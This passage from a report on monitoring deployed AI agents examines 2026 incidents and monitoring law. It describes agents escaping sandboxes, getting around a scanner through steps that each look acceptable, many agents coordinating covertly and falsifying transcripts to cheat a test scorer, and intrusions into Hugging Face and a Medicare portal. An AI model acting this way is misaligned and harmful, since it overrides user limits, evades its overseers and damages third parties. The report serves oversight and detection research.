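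The retailer could settle the question for its own agent by sending a random half of its customers to a copy whose memory it has frozen. Both copies would work in the same season, with the same product database and the same vendor's model, so a lasting difference in their failure rates would come from what the unfrozen copy had stored. This test would again require many labels, because staff would have to audit about 3,800 conversations from each copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3%. At a total of 20 conversations a day, the audit would take more than a year.

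## Failures found only after deployment

Real incidents are not limited, as simulations are, to the failures that designers made possible. Four incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to compare what earlier tests had found, what signs of trouble existed, who noticed them and how long that took. Two happened while people were using an agent for ordinary work, one inside OpenAI and one among Anthropic's customers. In the other two, agents in OpenAI's internal tests broke into other organisations' computers. Those tests were not deployments in the usual sense, but OpenAI, like the retailer, had to monitor a continuing stream of work that nobody had time to read.

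### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and it became known for disproving the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's evaluations missed but that appeared during limited internal use of the model.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can do. The new model often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, it worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules ask for submissions on GitHub, a public code-sharing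 site. The model followed the contest's rules instead, spending an hour finding a way out of the sandbox and then publishing its result. A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the escape.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, so pausing the agent could not undo the publication. Several later records cite the submission, including one from an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the same contest.

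In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. After a scanner blocked its first attempt, it worked around the scanner in steps that could each look acceptable. It wrote openly, in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. A control that checked one action at a time could not have detected the problem, which anyone could have seen by reading the whole record.

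OpenAI paused internal use because of incidents like these. It says it discovered them because use was limited and monitored, but it does not say whether a person or a program noticed first. It also does not say how long the model had been in use by then, so outsiders cannot calculate the detection delay.

### Judging the whole trajectory

The company then built a monitor that reads the trajectory as it grows, looking for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or the system. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether the work should continue.

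Reading whole trajectories takes a lot of compute. A monitor that rereads everything after each of 1,000 steps reads 500,500 steps in total, so for very long sessions an operator may have to check less often or summarise the earlier part. A summary might leave out the instruction that the agent is about to break. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its models, which were worse at remembering instructions in long runs until the company trained them to do better.

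OpenAI also turned the failures into new evaluations, and reports that models that improved on them behaved more safely in actual use. These evaluations are more realistic than invented ones because the situations occurred in practice. But they cover only failures already found, and if a company also trains its models on the same incidents, good results may not carry over to other incidents.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. Even if the safeguards had caught all of 20 replayed failures, they could still miss as many as 14% of similar failures, at 95% confidence.

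The replay has other limits. OpenAI could not rebuild the environments perfectly, and the model does not always repeat the same action, so when the monitor raises no alarm, the failure may not have recurred. OpenAI had also found all the failures in the set without the new monitor, and these may be easier to notice than other failures. A replay of bad cases also cannot measure false alarms. OpenAI says that the first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious and that it has since reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. Supporting that claim requires evidence on missed detections as well as false alarms.

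The severity ratings are also open to question. In one missed case, the model logged into its user's other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop, which did no harm because the command timed out. An operator who wants to know what the agent might do next time should probably rate the attempt as well as the result.

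OpenAI restored limited internal access after these tests. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is more reassuring if those weeks included many long sessions, but OpenAI does not say how many there were.

### The decline of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent. In March and April 2026 its users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes:

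| Change | In effect | Days | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly worse results, much faster replies |
| A bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | No fault found |
| An instruction to write shorter replies | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No decline found |

The tests did detect a small loss of quality from the first change. Anthropic had considered the loss acceptable in exchange for shorter waits, but users disagreed. An evaluation can estimate the size of such a loss, but customers decide whether to accept it.

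The second change was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour, but it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions, and became forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test that starts with a fresh session and finishes within an hour could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

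Anthropic tested the third change for several weeks and saw no decline. During the investigation, it removed lines from the agent's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means a fall from 80% to 77% of tasks solved, a tester would need about 2,900 tasks with each version of the instructions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Running both versions on the same tasks could reduce that number, but a small test could easily show no decline.

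Users noticed the problems first. Anthropic began investigating their reports in early March but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback, and neither its own use of the product nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. Because each change affected different users at different times, the combined effect looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a similar case from the year before, when three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse from August to early September 2025 and the first complaints were again hard to tell from ordinary ones.

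The volume of complaints is also a poor guide to when a fault is active. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on 14 April, after Anthropic had reversed the first change and released a fix for the second, but before it made the third. Some users may still have been running an older version, but a monitor that dated the fault by when the public reaction peaked would have picked a week when the current version contained none of the three faults.

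Other signals did not require judging the quality of the work. The bug made the system reprocess text instead of reusing a stored copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. A chart of processing per turn in resumed sessions might have shown a jump on 26 March. Anthropic could also compare affected users with customers who used the same models directly, without Claude Code. Those customers were unaffected, which suggested that the fault was in the product rather than the models.

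Anthropic's remedies make its tests more like actual use. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have, and it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the agent's instructions. It will gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. If Anthropic chooses the first users at random, it can compare them with the rest, as in the retailer's test of a frozen memory.

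### Agents that worked together

The most serious of the four incidents began in a security test. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and use security flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone. By accident, an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's target programs could not be solved in the intended way.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. On 8 July, some of the agents found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service. Within hours, more than 50 were taking part. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face,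 a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could cheat it.

Judging such a group task by task would be misleading. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but gave useful information to the others. In a table of results, these runs would look like ordinary failures. No single record could show how far one agent's influence reached. It handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

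Individual records did contain warnings. Many agents wrote excitedly in their reasoning that they had discovered others, and a simple text search for the message board's name later found it in 1,196 transcripts. A monitor that read every agent's reasoning could have found evidence of forbidden contact, but it would have had to connect the records to determine how many agents were involved and how they divided the work.

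Combining weak signals from many agents can also provide convincing evidence when each alarm alone is doubtful. Suppose a monitor checks 20,000 agents separately, wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones and catches half of those that take part in a joint plan. It raises about 1,000 alarms on a normal day and about 1,540 if 1,200 agents join a plan. Most of those alarms are still false, so an employee who checks them one by one may notice nothing unusual. But if errors are independent, the normal daily total has a standard deviation of only about 31, so an excess of 540 is too large to plausibly be chance.

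### Warnings that did not stop the agents

OpenAI had signs of trouble weeks before July. Its technical report on the incident dates the first notes between agents to 12 May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board. The staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run.

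A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service they were using to communicate. After discovering that agents had gained administrator rights, responders took the service offline and closed the weaknesses they knew about. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents had a new message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice and to act. The failure to act matters more for monitoring, because the alarm on 27 June came only a day after agents had gained administrator rights. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, or did not see its significance, when they dealt with the overload in early July. A faster detector would not have solved that problem. The participant in NIST's workshops who asked what the plan was for an anomaly had pointed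 to the same gap.

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, when Hugging Face shut them out. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection after it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

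On the same day, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention by its long-running model since restoring access. Both reports can be true because the safeguards did not cover every run. The report on the long-running model concerned internal use under the new safeguards, while the agents in the security test ran without the safeguards and automatic reviews that OpenAI uses in production. OpenAI had removed them to measure the models' full capabilities. It maintains that its production guardrails would have identified the incident as unsafe. Wijk and Greenblatt's team did not assess this, but thought it likely that one of the missing safeguards, a set of classifiers for cyberattacks, would have blocked many of the actions.

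### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate but chose the period and questions they would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that the period was narrow, giving it as 7 to 13 July. It formally began on 26 June, but Wijk and colleagues explain that nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI left out of scope the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

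The restriction removes the part most useful to this report. The May sightings and the 27 June decision would best show why monitoring failed, but the public has little about them beyond OpenAI's own account. The investigators did not see that account before publication and did not check its claims.

They had six days on the premises, instead of the two initially planned, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, or retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. They took no payment but used free computing credits worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that their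 wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their judgement calls.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI agents did much of the reading. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

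The records also had gaps. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every falsification the investigators found was small, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Their main findings rest on so many messages that these problems are unlikely to overturn them. Their conclusions about finer points, such as the agents' motives, are less certain.

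### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during an internal evaluation. After the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare refused it some data, the agent gained access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and opened non-public files. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

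OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. No alarm had gone off in the intervening 54 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages that the government released in November, reports that the company found the intrusion in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, this failure was visible in the record of one agent on one task.

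If the review covered 2 billion runs and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, it would have produced 20,000 false alarms. A search for something specific, such as access to government websites after a refusal, would leave fewer runs to check, but someone has to think of looking for it first. OpenAI told ITPro that it had been looking for misaligned activity, which is a broader category.

Australian government systems did not detect the intrusion either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

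Another 30 days passed before OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September. The company said it had been validating and investigating the facts. It sent its email to a public address for security tips, where staff found it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and according to documents described by Information Age, the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. The first notice came 84 days after the intrusion, and the failure had gone undetected for the first 54 of those days.

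OpenAI has since changed its monitoring. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports testimony that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, gave to a parliamentary committee in October. He said that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way, and that this allowed the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If the 48 hours ran from the access itself, the new system was about 40 times faster than in the Medicare case. If they ran from its discovery, they should be compared with the 30 days OpenAI took to report, and the figure doesn't measure how quickly the company detected the access. Either way, the evidence is limited to one incident, described by the company responsible.

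In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review of the incident, including mandatory reporting, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Earlier tests | Signal | Who noticed | Delay | Where the failure was visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Had not captured the behaviour | The model's actions and written reasoning | OpenAI, during monitored internal use | Not published | A sequence of actions within one task |
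| Claude Code | Small loss from one change, none from the others | Complaints, unusually fast use of allowances | Users | 4 to 34 days until Anthropic reversed each change | Many tasks, and long sessions for the bug |
| Hugging Face | Earlier runs had already revealed contact between agents | Messages in May, alarms on 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI staff in May, Hugging Face in July | About eight weeks from the first sighting by staff to OpenAI's discovery in July | Many agents together |
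| Medicare | No published result | Access to a portal after another site's refusal | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | 54 days, and 30 more until it told Australia | One task |

In all three OpenAI cases, agents kept going after a block, a refusal or an impossible task. An operator can count these events without knowing whether any task succeeded. For example, the retailer could count how often its agent tries another way to issue a refund after the payment system rejects one. Most of these attempts will be harmless, such as correcting a mistyped order number, so the count is more useful for choosing which conversations to audit than for deciding when to stop the agent.

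No monitor with a single unit of analysis would have suited all four cases. A check on whole trajectories could have caught the long-running model and the Medicare agent, but it might have missed the effect of Claude Code's shorter replies, because a 3% drop can't be seen in any one session. It also would have shown only fragments of the Hugging Face attack.

### How many failures stay unfound

Four case reports cannot show how often agents fail in these ways, because they omit the number of comparable runs without a failure. They also cannot show how well tests work in general, because they cover only failures that got past whatever tests came before. A company whose tests stop 99% of faults could produce the same report about a missed fault as a company whose tests stop half.

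The number of reports depends on how hard companies look for failures and on what they choose to disclose, and smaller operators may never look at all. In September, ITPro noted that OpenAI had revealed six other instances of misaligned behaviour by agents the week before. Such behaviour may have been becoming more common, or the company may only have started to search for it.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. If it had reviewed 300 million independent records with a perfect detector, the 95% upper bound on the rate would be about one in 100 million. If the detector caught only a tenth of cases, the bound would be about one in 10 million, and the same records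 could still contain about 30 undiscovered cases.

An operator can estimate how many failures it has missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose the first team finds 20 failures, the second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all failures, which puts the total at about 30. The two lists together contain 25, leaving about 5 unfound. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate is too low if the same failures are easy for both teams to find, which is likely when both use the same language model to read the records. It also leaves out any failure that neither team could recognise from the records, such as the refunds that the payment provider accepted but never paid.

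## How deployed agents are watched and what the law requires

People find failures only if they look for them, so it matters how closely they watch agents in everyday use. Some of the most detailed public data come from Anthropic, which sells agents. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, some from Claude Code and the rest from customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models.

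### How long agents work unattended

In Claude Code, a turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. In late September 2025, the longest one in 1,000 turns lasted more than about 25 minutes, and by early January 2026 they lasted more than 45 minutes. They have become somewhat shorter since mid-January, and Anthropic suggests that this is because the number of users doubled and people returned from the holidays to more narrowly defined work.

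The increase was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it. Users may also have come to trust the agent with larger tasks. But turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and a user may or may not watch the screen for the whole 45 minutes.

### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this about 20% of the time, and those with about 750 sessions did it more than 40% of the time. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

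That is plausible, but we can't tell from the interruption rate how well the strategy works, because nobody recorded which turns needed an interruption. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had enough help. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it context in about 3% of turns. That could be nearly all the turns that needed correction or context, or a small minority of them.

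The agent also stops on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. The retailer could count these questions as a proxy signal, though an agent may ask unnecessary questions and still miss the important ones.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends inserting known errors among the requests for approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Suppose the retailer plants 50 wrong refunds, with the payments blocked, and its staff catch 40. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 90%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or the measured catch rate will be too high.

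Reid and colleagues expect reviewers to miss more as the volume grows. People who see mostly correct output start to trust it without checking, and repeated requests for approval lead them to approve automatically. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum workload per reviewer and tracking how long each approval takes and how often reviewers overrule the agent. When the workload exceeds the limit, the operator should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Even a single user can have a lot to review. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

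### What one provider's logs leave out

Anthropic analysed 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls, the single actions in which an agent uses a tool, from customers' own agents. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. A person appeared to be involved in 67% of calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest. These shares are probably too high, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

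Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that average is a poor guide for the retailer because nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually undo a change, and at most a few percent came from customer service. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. The kettle refund takes about five calls, and two of them (about 40%), the payment and the confirmation, are hard to take back.

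The sample also gives more weight to agents that use tools often. An agent that makes 100 calls per task counts 20 times as much as one that makes five, so the percentages are shares of actions, not of deployments.

Some relevant information never reaches the model provider. Anthropic can see a call and the conversation that led to it, but it cannot reliably link separate requests into one session. It might see a refund for a kettle on Monday without knowing that the same customer received another refund on Friday. It cannot tell whether a cryptocurrency trade was real or part of a test, and it does not see later reviews in the systems of the business using the model. A retailer, by contrast, knows its orders and customers but may not know that the provider has changed the model.

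### What practitioners told NIST

Split records were one of many complaints in the workshops behind the NIST report on monitoring. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring:

| Category | What an operator watches | Example for the retailer |
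|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct refunds |
| Operational | Whether the service stays available and consistent | Slow or failed replies |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Customers who misunderstand an answer |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Fraudulent claims |
| Compliance | Laws, standards and internal rules | Missing legal notices |
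| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Worse service for one group of customers |

Participants did not know how to tell when a model had become stale, and some asked whether anyone had established a baseline to compare it with. One asked what happens to drift monitoring when operators act quickly on what they find. If the retailer's staff correct the agent's instructions every time the flag rate rises, the rate may stay near 1% while the agent needs more and more corrections, so the retailer should also count the corrections.

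Getting labels was another common problem. Rao and colleagues cite Dolin and colleagues, who describe labels after deployment as often delayed, costly or unavailable. User feedback did not make up for this, because participants expected only unhappy customers to answer pop-up surveys.

Logs are hard to combine when the parts of a system run on different machines. If the payment provider's clock is four seconds behind the retailer's, a refund can appear to go out before the agent requested it. Communication delays also make it impossible to record the state of every agent in a group at the same instant. Employees who use AI tools through personal accounts may leave no record with their employer.

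Participants disagreed on how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others asked whether a fixed schedule or particular events should trigger a new evaluation. The retailer probably needs both. A chart of flags takes few resources to run all the time, while a new model or a longer return window is a reason for an extra audit.

Participants also asked who should monitor agents and who can act on the findings. If refunds go missing, the fault may be with the model's developer, the agent's vendor, the payment provider or the retailer. Each can fix only its own part, and several participants saw little incentive for companies to report incidents to one another.

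A qualitative survey like this one can show that people in many organisations run into these problems and lack agreed methods for solving them, but not how common the problems are or whether any method works. The organisers asked about gaps and barriers, so they were bound to collect a long list of them. They also relied on notes because they did not record the workshops.

Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored because workshop participants raised them more often than the reviewed papers did, but this could also reflect who attended. At the largest workshop, about 84 of the 157 participants identified as academic researchers and about 42 as businesses or platforms that deploy or distribute AI, with some choosing several roles. The literature review also stopped in June 2025, before most of the evidence on long-running agents appeared.

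### Approving work that nobody can list

Somebody in the organisation has to approve an agent's release before it can be monitored in use. In conventional risk management, an assessor examines each new activity in advance, with its full scope written down. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can write down the full scope of a general-purpose agent, which may also behave differently when the same situation recurs. Many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot describe.

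Organisations usually respond by restricting the agent until it fits the existing procedure. Reid and colleagues consulted industry representatives in 2026 and found that most customer-facing agents had narrow roles and strict limits. Agents with more freedom mainly worked inside companies, producing output that a person or program could check. Restricting agents makes approval easier, but it rules out many uses where a flexible agent would be valuable.

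An assessor could approve the three main functions of the retailer's agent, which are looking up orders, explaining the returns policy and giving refunds up to the purchase price. That approval would not cover a second refund for the same kettle, or a habit of refunding everyone who threatens a bad review. Customers can also send their own AI agents to ask for refunds. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may wrongly treat such a deployment as fully under its control, even though it includes agents that the company does not govern.

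They offer two alternatives. In the first, a reviewer approves the agent's plans instead of the agent itself. This could work for a large, infrequent job, such as repricing the whole catalogue. It suits refunds less well, because reading 500 plans a day at two minutes each would take almost 17 hours. Approving a plan also does not guarantee that the agent will follow it.

The second alternative is to treat the agent like an apprentice and gather evidence about it over time. The retailer might begin with refunds under 20 dollars, check every one, and raise the limit as the record grows. Reid and colleagues caution, however, that an organisation cannot discipline an AI system or hold it to account as it can an apprentice.

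Unlike an apprentice, an agent can change overnight if the vendor replaces its model, making much of the earlier evidence obsolete. Copies of one agent also share its flaws, so a mistake in one conversation may be happening in a hundred others. Raising the agent's limit in steps still seems better than a single approval before release, because the retailer learns from the agent's actual work. But a named person has to be answerable for each increase, and the retailer should lower the limit after a major update until it has new evidence.

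### Whom the European rules cover

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this monitoring by law. It applies to providers, wherever they are based, that place AI systems on the EU market (amended text published by Osborne Clarke, 2026). A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and offers or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. The retailer is a deployer if it buys a finished agent, but it may be a provider if it builds one on a rented model.

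The main monitoring duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists high-risk fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. AI built into certain products covered by EU safety law is also high-risk. An agent that refunds kettles normally is not, but the retailer's agent might become high-risk if it began to judge which customers are creditworthy enough to pay in instalments. Zhang and Esposito's interviewing agent would probably be high-risk if it assessed candidates in the EU.

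The rules for systems in the listed fields, known as stand-alone systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that Cooley reports entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed both:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
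| AI built into products covered by safety law | 2 August 2028 |

AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, describes the change as a postponement of the legal framework for high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* also records a grace period for the monitoring duty. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which covers incident reporting, still gives the date of 2 August 2026. But that article concerns only high-risk systems, so it has little practical effect before the later dates.

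High-risk systems already on the market at the relevant date come under the new requirements only if their design changes substantially afterwards. The law firm Cobalt notes that the regulation does not define "substantial". If a vendor replaces the language model in its interviewing agent in January 2028, it may be unclear whether the requirements apply. They probably do not apply if the agent drifts without anyone redesigning it.

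### Monitoring, suspending and reporting

Article 72 of the Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to set up and document a post-market monitoring system. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use these data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

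Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must notify the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

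Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. An incident is serious if a malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

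The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

The European Commission published draft guidance and a template for these reports, and accepted comments until 7 November 2025. According to Hunton, the draft's examples of an incident or malfunction include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A provider can notice a drop in accuracy only if it has enough labels to measure it. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but that was before the Omnibus, and the Commission's page still lists the guidance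 as a draft.

### Duties on the developers of models

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work and include the language models inside most agents. Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The Omnibus's new dates for high-risk systems do not postpone this duty.

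The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

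California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

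Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Laws on products for sale can miss internal use, and three of the four incidents described earlier took place in OpenAI's internal work. But the California law is about catastrophic risks, so a model that sends refunds to the wrong customers is outside its scope.

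### The laws applied to a customer-service agent

None of these incident-reporting rules would normally cover the kettle refunds. Even if the retailer's agent were high-risk, most of the choices about monitoring would remain open:

| Duty | Failure measure | Time allowed to detect a failure | Power to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 72, provider's monitoring | The Act's general requirements, with no set failure rate | None set | Not in this article, but a provider must correct, withdraw or disable a system that breaks the rules |
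| Article 26, deployer's monitoring | Taken from the provider's instructions | None set | Yes, the deployer must suspend use if there is a risk to health, safety or rights |
| Article 73, incident reports | Listed kinds of serious harm | None set | No |
| Article 55, general-purpose models | Serious incidents | None set | No |
| California's SB 53 | Listed kinds of critical incident | None set | No |

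The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured it. A deployer could use that figure as a baseline, but the provider chooses the measure, and an accuracy of 98% would allow ten bad conversations among the retailer's 500 a day. The law also doesn't specify how many conversations to audit or how many false alarms are acceptable. This flexibility is reasonable, since a single number would hardly suit both a recruiter and a medical device, but it means a company could document a monitoring system that detects very little.

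All the reporting deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the Australian government 30 days after it discovered the intrusion. A binding 15-day rule could have brought that warning forward by about two weeks, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

A deadline of this kind can also discourage monitoring, since a company that monitors less will learn of fewer incidents and have fewer to report. Article 72 counters this incentive by requiring companies to collect data actively, but its effect will depend on whether authorities treat a weak monitoring system as a breach in itself.

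The rules on stopping an agent are more concrete. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, and Article 26 requires that they have the authority to act. These rules address a problem that better detection cannot solve. In June, for example, OpenAI's staff received an alarm but advised against stopping the run. But the law does not specify which alarms should trigger a stop, and a rise in wrong refunds from 1% to 3% would probably not count as a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

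The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does apply to the retailer if it serves customers in the EU. The retailer must normally report a leak of customers' addresses to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it, whether an agent or an employee caused it. For ordinary mistakes, the retailer has to rely on its contracts. It could require the vendor to announce every model update, keep the old version available for a month and respond to an alarm within a day.

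### Privacy and the length of the record

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. The GDPR, however, allows a company to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as necessary.

There is a good case for keeping detailed records for a long time. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching old runs, 54 days after it happened. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it might never have found the intrusion. The retailer also needs old conversations when a customer disputes a refund weeks later, or when staff discover a fault and want to know who else it affected.

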